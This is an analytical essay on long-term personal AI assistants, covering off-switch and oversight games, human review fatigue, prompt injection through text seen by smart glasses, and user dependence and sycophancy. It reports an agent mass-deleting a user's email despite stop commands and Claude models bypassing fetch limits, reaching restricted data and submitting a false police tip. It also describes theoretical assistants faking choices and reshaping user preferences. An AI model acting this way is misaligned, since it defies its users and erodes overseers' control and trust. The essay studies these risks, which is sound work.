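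If the user knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that won't work, they learn more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore compare whole policies as well as single actions, and prove that there is always a best pair of policies without interference in that broader sense. This depends on the user knowing the assistant's policy, which is a lot to expect with a learned system that changes from month to month. A note under the apartment list, such as "three places hidden because of landlord complaints", would at least reveal the part of the policy that matters at that moment.

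### Faked choices and short summaries

Talking doesn't remove every incentive to interfere. Emmons and colleagues give an example in which the assistant has a reason to learn what the user prefers. The user has to pick one of two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips, and a little about the brand of its ordinary processor. Today both computers have only ordinary processors, but the assistant can make one look as if it is built around graphics chips. Later, the assistant must pick a computer for a bigger job on the user's behalf.

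If the assistant shows the true choice, the user gets their preferred brand, worth 1, but the assistant has to guess what they want for the bigger job, which is worth 10 if it guesses right. With even odds, the total is 6 on average. If the assistant fakes the choice, the user's pick reveals what they want for the bigger job. They get their preferred brand only half the time, but the average total rises to 10.5. An assistant that fully shares its user's goals would therefore trick them to learn their preferences. It would do so even if it could send the user any message, as long as the user picked what looked best and couldn't reply. If both can talk, the assistant doesn't need the trick, because in this example it can find out by asking a single question.

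Another exception can arise even when neither the user nor the assistant has private information, if the user makes mistakes. For example, a user might have to choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so the better setting has an expected value of 4 for a user who reads only the summary.

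The user picks an option worth *v* with a probability proportional to exp(*βv*). Here a larger *β* means a more careful user, the reverse of its meaning in the off-switch game. When *β* is 1, the results are:

| What the user reads | How much better the right setting looks | How often they pick it | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, when the difference is large | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
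| Manual, when the difference is small | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |

The two manual rows average 3.86, slightly less than the figure for the summary. A user who knows that little is at stake gets careless, and the summary prevents this by making every choice look fairly important.

The gain is only 0.07, and it depends on how careful the user is. At *β* = 0.1, which describes someone who chooses almost at random, the summary yields 2.39 and the manual 2.60. Withholding the manual from this user therefore loses 0.21, about three times the gain. Saving the user the effort of reading a long document is probably the better reason to offer a summary, but the calculation leaves it out. An assistant can save that effort without hiding anything by showing the summary first and keeping the manual one tap away.

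### If the payoffs differ, or questions cost something

These results all assume that the user and the assistant receive the same payoff. Suppose the assistant also counts a commission of 3 for its provider. Buying a book that leaves the user 2 worse off then scores +1, while waiting for a user who would refuse scores 0, so the assistant buys it. Sharing more of the user's senses wouldn't fix this, and could make it worse by showing the assistant which purchases the user never checks.

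The shared payoff may also leave out something the user cares about. Garber and colleagues warn that if it does, an assistant that avoids the off switch to maximize that payoff could be doing something the user wouldn't want. In the file deletion game, the best plan without sharing earns 0.75 more than always waiting, but the assistant acts unasked half the time. If each unasked action harms the user by more than 1.5 in ways the payoff leaves out, the user is better off with an assistant that always waits.

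The off-switch results also assume that there is no penalty for asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) includes one and shows that a question can fail for another reason. A warehouse robot's sensors detect that a shelf bracket is broken, which its supervisor can't see. Fetching an item quickly is worth −840 on average if the bracket is broken and +430 if it is sound. The supervisor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that something is wrong, so fetching the item quickly looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

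Even with the same information, whether the robot asks depends on how the supervisor will interpret the question. If the supervisor treats it as routine, they will say yes. Asking would then lose 100 and gain nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a problem, the question serves as a warning. The supervisor says no, and the two lose 100 instead of 840.

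Tong suggests designing the interface so that questions are credible, for example by keeping them rare. A user who is asked about every coffee purchase would learn to approve without reading, even when something is wrong. Over repeated rounds, the supervisor can also learn from accidents or earlier warnings, but relying on accidents is a poor plan for a personal assistant because the first one could empty the user's bank account.

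### If there is more than one decision

Garber and colleagues' game ends after one decision, while a personal assistant makes thousands. Some of the assistant's actions may make it harder for the user to intervene next time.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps, with the original off-switch game as a special case. Its AI learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when it is low. It does this because of the rewards it has learned, not because it is unsure what the person wants, so the user's protection depends on how good those rewards are.

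*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an assistant that defers regardless of what it or the user knows. It gets separate scores for waiting, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and being useful, with weights that put waiting first and usefulness last. Nayebi proves that, in a single step, this assistant waits whenever it can, whatever it and the user have observed and even if the user makes mistakes. This is stricter than Benavoli and colleagues' rule, which applies only after the user orders the assistant to stop.

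In the file deletion game, such an assistant would earn 1 for waiting silently and 2 for waiting and telling the user which code it had. It has a reason to tell them because usefulness still counts a little. However, it asks about everything, so the scheme is much better suited to a bank transfer than to a shopping list.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to many steps and adds a meter for gradual loss of control that goes up with each risky action. The extension allows for small errors in learning and planning, but it requires a safety margin larger than anything the assistant could gain from later steps. Given how Nayebi defines the margins, this is possible only if each step counts for less than a ninth as much as the one before. An assistant that made one decision a day would have to give a decision a week away less than a millionth of the weight it gives today's.

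## Can a user check an assistant that acts for months?

Summer Yue works on AI safety at Meta. In February 2026 she asked an agent running on OpenClaw, the program that also carries out tasks for VisionClaw, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails in bulk without asking her.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and typed "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on.

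A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job nears that limit, the agent software replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue says her inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which removed her instruction to wait. When she later asked whether the agent remembered the instruction, it answered "Yes, I remember," according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. That answer is poor evidence against her explanation, because her question had just mentioned the instruction.

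Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The command in the screenshot moved emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue could probably have recovered most of them.

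The rule to ask before acting failed first. It existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and no other software enforced it. The remote stop failed next, because typing "stop" into the chat did not halt the program. Theoretical models of deference assume a working off switch, but Yue could stop the program only from her desk.

She had used the same arrangement for weeks on a small test inbox, and called her overconfidence a "rookie mistake". According to her, the test couldn't have revealed the fault because the small inbox never triggered compaction. Since she wanted only suggestions, letting the agent read her email but not delete it would have been a simpler and effective safeguard.

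### What there is to check

Over months, a user may need to find out what the assistant perceived, inferred and did, and on whose authority. Suppose the user's glasses record an electricity bill, and the assistant pays $140 from the user's account. The user might have a log, an approval prompt before each payment, a limit on spending or permissions, and a way to undo actions.

The amount on the bill may really have been $110. A log can settle this if it includes the image that the assistant read. Keeping every image is hardly practical, since 12 hours of wear at one frame a second produces 43,200 of them, many showing other people. If the log keeps only the image that led to each action, it leaves out whatever the assistant overlooked, such as a note on the back about an automatic payment. An approval prompt is better for catching a misread number, because it can show the image beside the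 amount while the user still has the bill at hand. Limits and undo don't show what the assistant saw, but they can reduce the damage from a misreading.

The assistant also inferred that the user wanted to pay the bill rather than dispute it. A log can store the model's explanation, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. The user can see the inference if the prompt is "You aren't disputing this bill, are you?" but not if it is only "Pay $140?" A spending limit restricts the size of a payment, whether or not the inference behind it is right. If the user reverses the payment, the assistant has evidence that something was wrong but may not be able to tell whether it was the amount, the timing or the account.

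Logs are most useful for establishing what the assistant did, as long as the bank or the email program writes them. An agent's own summary may conceal failures, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing it with the raw record. An approval prompt describes a planned action, which may differ from what the assistant then does. A spending limit works even when nobody is watching, but it has to cover totals over time as well as single payments, because even a cap of $200 a day allows $6,000 in a month. Undo can restore a deleted email or a moved appointment if the user notices the mistake in time, but it can't take back an email that someone has read.

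Over months, it is easy to lose track of what an assistant is authorized to do. Suppose the user told the assistant in March to pay household bills and in June to leave the electricity bill alone, but the assistant later paid it anyway. With a log that links the payment to the March instruction, the user would at least be able to see that the assistant relied on an outdated permission. A hold on the electricity company, stored in the payment software, would have prevented the payment even if compaction had removed the June instruction. An approval prompt lets the user newly authorize a single action, but this means little if the user taps "yes" without reading. Undoing the payment afterward doesn't make it authorized, and the company may already have taken it as acceptance of the bill.

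### An hour a day

If the assistant takes 200 actions a day and the user spends 20 seconds checking each, checking takes about 67 minutes a day, or more than 400 hours a year, which is about ten working weeks. If 99 percent of the actions are right, the user checks 198 correct actions a day to find two mistakes. VisionClaw's four diary users each made only about ten requests per day of use, but a single request can require many actions.

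Checking whole errands is quicker. If the 200 actions make up ten errands that each take a minute to review, the user finishes in ten minutes. But an errand is less reliable than each of its steps. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer whom Goldman interviewed, said that a system with 95 percent accuracy per step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If errors are independent, 64 percent of 20-step errands contain at least one error at that accuracy, and 18 percent do at 99 percent accuracy. The user won't always be able to spot the mistake in the finished result.

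### How checking decays

These calculations assume that the user is as attentive in the sixth month as on the first day. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, because supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They build on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that an operator gets less practice as a machine works better, and so is less prepared for its rare failures.

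People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them, which researchers call approval fatigue. People are also more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Chatbot users have taken fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People also find it hard to switch from quick, habitual judgment to careful analysis in the middle of a task, as they must when one unusual request appears among 50 routine ones.

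Most of this evidence comes from coding, chatbots and older kinds of automation. It suggests that users of a personal assistant are likely to check it less carefully over time, but it gives no estimate of how fast. Some relaxation is reasonable. Someone who has checked 300 actions without finding a mistake has some evidence that the assistant is reliable, although an assistant with a 1 percent error rate would produce such a run about one time in 20. But the record covers only the situations that came up, so Yue's weeks of good results were evidence only about small inboxes.

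Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop that starts when a tired user approves a plan because its summary is confident and easy to skim. If the provider counts approvals as successes and trains on them, the assistant learns to write more summaries of that kind, and users check even less. The user's fatigue then widens the gap between immediate approval and reflective benefit. An agent that could predict what its user never inspects could also confine its failures to those parts of its work.

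Proposed remedies include having users record their own decision before they see the agent's, grouping related actions for review, and planting known errors to see whether users catch them. Suppose an assistant plants 20 harmless errors over a few months and the user catches 12, or 60 percent. If the user has also caught nine real mistakes, there were probably about 15 in total, and the user missed about six. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

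Other remedies are for workplaces, where an employer can arrange shifts, move people between tasks, and give the review to someone who doesn't benefit from the result. At home, the reviewer is also the person who wants the errand done. That user could ask a relative to check large payments, as Gwern's great-aunt has her daughter vet callers. An assistant could also time the user's approvals. Approvals that take two seconds regardless of the amount suggest that the user isn't reading the requests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring at work is a form of surveillance. At home, it would give the provider a record of when its customer is least careful.

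One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent needs the user to authorize actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The second point is weaker, since users may well learn which few kinds of action deserve attention even if agents keep changing.

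They argue that better explanations and fuller logs help but don't solve the problem, because both still depend on the user's attention and a persuasive explanation can increase misplaced trust. Eye2Eye's visible, correctable guesses reduced errors, but the sessions lasted only a few minutes, too short for fatigue to set in.

Others expect that well-aligned systems won't need close supervision, but Mitchell and colleagues consider this unproven. They point out that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight if those people have stopped checking. They also concede that users may dislike designs that make them think harder. That may be the most serious obstacle for a consumer product, because customers can choose an assistant that requires less thought.

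### Letting the assistant choose when to ask

The load would be much smaller if the assistant asked only when it mattered. *The Oversight Game* models this as a choice that both sides make at every step, without seeing the other's choice. The assistant acts or asks, while the user trusts or oversees:

| | User trusts | User oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant acts | The planned action goes ahead | The planned action goes ahead |
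| Assistant asks | The planned action goes ahead | The user can replace the action or shut the assistant down |

The user can intervene only if the assistant asks. The researchers chose this rule to study what would make an assistant defer when nobody can force it to. At 6:03, Yue was in the upper right cell, watching closely but unable to change anything.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which more autonomy doesn't harm the user. It applies to games in which the value each side expects has two parts:

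*V*<sub>A</sub> = *Φ* + *U*<sub>A</sub> for the assistant, and *V*<sub>H</sub> = *Φ* + *U*<sub>H</sub> for the user

The user and the assistant share *Φ*. *U*<sub>A</sub> depends only on the user's policy, and *U*<sub>H</sub> only on the assistant's. If the assistant does better because it stops asking in one kind of situation, the whole gain must come from *Φ*, since the user's policy, and therefore *U*<sub>A</sub>, hasn't changed. The user shares that gain, and so can't lose overall as long as *U*<sub>H</sub> doesn't fall, meaning that being asked has no separate benefit for the user. The paper calls this condition the ask-burden assumption.

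Long-term use makes that assumption less plausible. If acting alone raises *Φ* by 2, but being asked was worth 3 to the user because it kept them informed and practised, the assistant gains 2 and the user loses 1. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence suggests that consultation can have this kind of value, at least while the user still reads the questions.

If both sides receive the same reward, the condition holds because any gain for the assistant is also a gain for the user. A weaker version of the theorem allows small private differences in reward, but its guarantee can be very loose. With differences of up to 0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the user could lose as much as 40 points.

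The first experiment took place on a grid, with a penalty of 50 points for entering lava and 0.1 for each question or check. After an agent had learned an efficient route, the researchers placed lava across it in three places. The simulated overseer could recognize lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so it corrected the agent with a random safe move. During training, the violation rate fell from about 15 percent to zero. Questions and checks, which both sides at first chose about half the time, fell to 28 percent of steps. A supervisor who is worse than the agent at the task can therefore still be useful if they can recognize danger.

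A more realistic test used 144 tasks with tools such as email, smart locks and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange but gives no amount. The researchers trained on 114 tasks and tested on the other 30, with these average results over ten runs:

| | Assistant asked | Overseer checked |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

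At these rates, an assistant that takes ten risky and 190 safe actions a day would ask the user about 17 questions a day. At 20 seconds each, answering them would take less than six minutes, compared with 67 minutes if the assistant asked about every action. It would take a risky action without asking about once every 17 days.

The overseer in this test, however, was a second language model, which doesn't get bored, whereas a user would have to keep reading the 17 questions and might. The researchers had also specified which steps were risky and how bad each outcome would be, and both models were trained on that information. The experiment shows that two programs can learn to coordinate when someone has already defined the dangers. A personal assistant would have to recognize dangers in its user's life that nobody had identified for it.

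### Text and speech from strangers

An assistant decides when to ask its user partly from what it perceives, and other people control much of what it perceives. A language model takes in the user's request and the camera image together, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish its user's commands from other words in view. Text on a sign, a letter or a screen can therefore redirect it, and so can speech from a loudspeaker or a passer-by. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Gwern hopes that a model trained to serve one person would resist strangers' commands, but such a model would still have to read what strangers write.

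*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text in view of smart glasses could change a model's output as an attacker wanted. Across 12 models, this happened in up to 96 percent of simulated cases and up to 60 percent of real-world ones. These are the highest rates rather than typical ones, but they are still very high for a device that someone with poor eyesight might ask whether the path ahead is safe. The team built two defenses that reduced the attacks' success rate. The study examined what models tell the wearer, but if an assistant can also spend money, the same error could lead to a payment.

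A user who sees what the assistant sees may still miss a malicious instruction, because people ignore most of the text around them. A log might record that the assistant followed an instruction without showing that it came from a poster. An approval prompt helps if it names the source, as in "The request for this payment came from a notice on the wall". Limits on what the assistant can do don't depend on anyone noticing the trick. If the assistant can pay only companies that the user has approved, it can't pay a forged bill from an unknown company.

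### Agents that work around restrictions

Limits help only if the assistant can't get around them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

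Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". A user would welcome persistence from an assistant that finds another florist when the first is closed, but over months the assistant will also encounter paywalls, login pages and its user's own spending cap. The link-shortening cases show that enforcing a limit in separate software isn't enough if the limit has a gap.

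One case also shows how long a mistake can go unnoticed. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) recounts that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It was working on an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The assignment gave it broad authority to act on websites, but nobody had asked it to contact the police. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, 81 days after Claude submitted it.

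*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely, and that it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. These cases show that current models sometimes try to get around restrictions even when no attacker is involved. They come from tests and the company's own use, so they can't tell us how often a customer's assistant would do the same.

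A user without time to read the log could have another model read it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this kind of review. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January, which the company discovered in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. One person spending 20 seconds on each of those would need about 25 working years. The wider search found all four known incidents and no others as severe, which is encouraging, though it relied on Claude to judge Claude's behavior. Automated review can cover far more than a user could, but a mistake that surfaces after seven months may be too late to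 undo, since Gmail, for example, would have emptied Yue's trash after one month.

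## What long-term help does to the user's goals and abilities

An assistant that made no mistakes could still change its user. Suppose it spends a year planning someone's dinners, ordering the ingredients and talking them through each recipe. By then, the user may like different food, be worse at cooking without instructions, and no longer choose what to eat because a suggestion is always ready.

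Long-term help can change a user's tastes, weaken their skills, and lead them to leave choices to the assistant. These effects can occur separately, although people often call them all dependence. For example, one user may come to love lentils and still pick every meal and cook it from memory. Another may keep the same tastes and skills but leave every choice to the assistant.

Any of the three effects may be welcome. A user who hoped to eat less meat will be glad of the new tastes. Losing a skill does little harm to someone who never enjoyed cooking and will always have help, but it matters to someone who cooks for pleasure or whose provider may shut down. A tired parent may be relieved to stop deciding what to have for dinner, but perhaps not how to bring up the children. The user can usually judge whether losing a skill or handing over a decision was worth it, but a change of goals is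 harder to judge because it also changes the person judging it.

### A user who is easier to please

In an assistance game, the user's goal *θ* never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their *θ* covers everything about a person's state of mind that affects how they rate what happens, including beliefs and emotions. At each step, the assistant's action can affect both the next state of the world and the next *θ*.

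In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health earns higher ratings than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

A small case with numbers shows why it's hard to settle whose ratings should count. Suppose a user wants to learn the piano. Each month, the assistant can fill their free evenings with practice, fill them with well-chosen television series, or leave them alone. After one month of series, the user would rather watch than play. Otherwise they still want to play. So the user has two possible later selves, a player and a viewer, who rate the same year very differently:

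| Twelve months of | The player's rating | The viewer's rating | Sum of both | Rated each month by the self of that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice (player +2 a month, viewer −3) | +24 | −36 | −12 | +24 |
| Series (player −4 a month, viewer +5) | −48 | +60 | +12 | +51 |
| Evenings left alone (0 for both) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant serves the earlier self, who wants to play, it arranges practice. If it tries to get the best rating at the end of the year, it can choose which self will give that rating. It turns the user into a viewer, because the viewer's 60 is higher than the player's 24. It would do this even if it planned only one month ahead, because the viewer's 5 is higher than the player's 2.

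An assistant that adds up ratings as they come in loses 4 points in the first month of series and gains 5 in every later month. Practice is better over two months, the plans tie over three, and series win from four months on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a class of cases with two selves. If the changed self would give higher average ratings in the long run than the original self ever could, an assistant that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to bring about the change. An assistant that looks only one step ahead has a different problem, since it may offer clickbait that later loses it the user's trust.

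Adding the two selves' ratings favors series, but only because the viewer has stronger feelings. If the viewer's ratings were half as large, the total would favor practice. A more cautious rule, which Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability, accepts a plan only if every possible self rates it at least as highly as having no assistant. No mixture of practice and series meets that condition here, so the assistant must not try to change how the user spends the evenings.

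Most people would probably side with the player. But suppose the numbers stay the same and the assistant instead turns a happy television watcher into a pianist. Many people would now approve. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples, where changing the story but not the mathematics can make the same influence look desirable. We therefore can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are legitimate.

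Siding with the earlier self also has drawbacks. If the user lost interest in the piano through experience, an assistant still serving the old goal would try to revive that interest. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and he then hates that life.

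The paper compares eight ways of choosing whose ratings count. Each either leaves room for influence the user may not want or makes the assistant so cautious that it often does nothing. One uses the ratings of the person the user would have become without the assistant, but after several years of help nobody could know who that person would be.

This is also a problem for the third view, because it relies on the later judgment of someone the assistant has helped to shape. The user could partly address this by writing down in January which changes in themselves they would welcome and which they would regret, then rereading the note in December. They could still overrule the note, but they would notice that they were doing so.

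### When users hand over their decisions

Carroll and colleagues' results are theoretical, but *Who's in Charge?* examined what people do with current assistants by analyzing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It treats people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition differs from empowerment as an assistant's objective, which measures what a person is able to bring about.

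A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such distortion. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| Potential distortion | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
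|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Asking Claude "should I send this now?" about a minor message counts as mild dependence. In the worst cases, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges and tell them how many hours to wait before sending each one. Some people who depended heavily on Claude asked it whether to shower or eat first. Most of them had at least some human support, but that support had collapsed for about a quarter of those with moderate or severe dependence.

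Users asked Claude for verdicts and scripts, and Claude usually supplied them. It rarely pushed people into this. About 1 in 5,600 conversations showed signs that someone had acted against their own values. Often they had sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it, and some wrote, "It wasn't me."

The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three types of distortion. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted on distorted value judgments or on decisions they had handed over to the assistant. This drop partly results from the method, because the researchers used regret as one sign of these cases. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because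 they didn't know the beliefs were false.

Training an assistant directly on such ratings would reward some of the conversations most likely to harm users. Anthropic's own training signal was less worrying in one test. The researchers had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to provoke disempowering answers, then selected among them using the company's preference model, which scores answers during training. This had little effect on the rate of disempowering answers.

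The researchers judged each conversation separately, so the study can't show whether the severe cases, 1 in 6,000 conversations, came from many people once each or from a few people every day, or what happened to anyone afterwards. Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because of the models, the users or the choice of which conversations to rate.

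These rates could be higher or lower for an assistant that is always present. A chat user has to open the program, describe the problem, and copy out the answer, and each step gives them a moment to reconsider. An assistant that listens all day and can send messages would remove those steps. It would also be present for more of the riskiest conversations. About 8 percent of chats about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with under 1 percent of chats about software, the most common topic.

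On the other hand, a chatbot gets only the user's side of a quarrel. The distorted beliefs in the study were most often about what other people think or feel, and an assistant that had heard the partner might correct the user's account of what was said. It could also notice the next morning that the user regretted sending a message. How well it would use that information depends on what its provider rewards.

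### More use, more agreement

Two trials from 2026 followed people over more than one conversation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for the third.

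With each session, participants felt closer to the chatbot, found it more useful and were more inclined to take its advice. They felt equally close to it whether or not it had any information about them. If that holds over longer periods, frequent contact may matter more than how much the assistant remembers. The rate at which participants disclosed personal details grew faster with the chatbot that remembered them, though they didn't report feeling any more open with it.

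After five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalization were less comfortable than before asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. People in the questionnaire group stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so is less of a substitute for a friend. But every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering the same questions every day.

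The second trial tested sycophancy, agreement that pleases the user at the cost of accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

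People with the affirming chatbot had a weaker preference than the neutral group for advice from friends and family over advice from the AI, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale. They were also less satisfied with real social contact, rating it 5.51 against 5.70 in the neutral group. Both effects are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. But the chatbot kept no memory between conversations, and people used it for only three weeks, while a personal assistant might run for years.

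Users may also choose flattery themselves. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent picked the affirming one as the style they most wanted to continue with. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one tended to praise its objectivity.

Sycophancy is common in current models, though estimates depend on what researchers count. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which models were sycophantic in 58.2 percent of cases on medical and mathematical questions. In 14.7 percent, the model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed, which is a better measure of the harm. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a test of 11 models, which affirmed whichever side the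 user took in 48 percent of moral conflicts. A comparison of 17 models found that alignment training made sycophancy worse, while larger models and those trained in reasoning were more resistant. Anthropic reports that the rate has fallen with each generation of its models.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that models agree more readily with statements than with questions, and more readily still when the user sounds certain. This is especially relevant to an assistant with a microphone, which hears its user make confident statements all day, whereas someone typing to a chatbot often asks a question. Rephrasing the user's words as a question reduced sycophancy more than instructing the model not to flatter, and an assistant could rephrase them automatically before it answers.

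A sycophantic adviser may still be better than none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people who consulted a standard model made more accurate choices on average where there was a correct answer, even though the model was measurably sycophantic. Their choices also became more alike, whereas an echo chamber would have driven them apart. Making the model more sycophantic weakened that convergence. The researchers acknowledge that the effect could be different where a person's identity is at stake, as in politics. Many of the questions people would bring to a personal assistant also have no correct answer.

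### What people can do when the help stops

People can do worse without their assistant than with it even if they haven't lost any skill. To measure lost skill, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) instead proposes the skilling effect, which is how well people decide once the assistance is gone minus how well the same people would have decided if they had never had it. A negative value means that the assistance has made them worse at deciding.

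A randomized experiment can estimate the effect of past help, even though nobody can observe the same person both with and without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems. Half could consult GPT-5, which had the answers ready, until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. Participants could skip problems, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping was a sign of giving up.

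Among the 305 people analyzed in the first experiment, those who had used the AI solved 57 percent of the last three problems and the others solved 74 percent. The gap was 0.45 standard deviations, but it was probably exaggerated because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems. Weak participants with the AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

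The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the help began. With 585 people in the analysis, the AI group solved 71 percent and the control group 77 percent, a gap of 0.20 standard deviations. They also skipped more often, 10 percent against 7, but that difference wasn't significant. The way people used the AI seemed to matter:

| How people in the second experiment used the AI | Share of the AI group | Solved without help at the end |
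|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| Control group, which had no AI | – | 77% |

The groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so the ones who ignored it may have been more determined. The test also came minutes after the help ended, so the result may reflect missed practice or annoyance at losing the tool rather than a lasting loss of ability.

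Other studies of learning had similar results, with exceptions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in which unrestricted AI help raised high-school students' scores during mathematics practice but lowered them afterwards. A tutor designed to guide students largely avoided the harm. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers worked with or without AI. Those who had it understood the code less well, were worse at debugging and didn't save a significant amount of time. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

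There are exceptions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a 2024 study in which people benefited from AI help and showed no later decline, and another in which explanations that contrasted the options improved people's independent performance. A randomized trial listed in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) found that students did better with an AI tutor than in an active-learning class. So the design of the help matters a great deal, at least when people are still learning.

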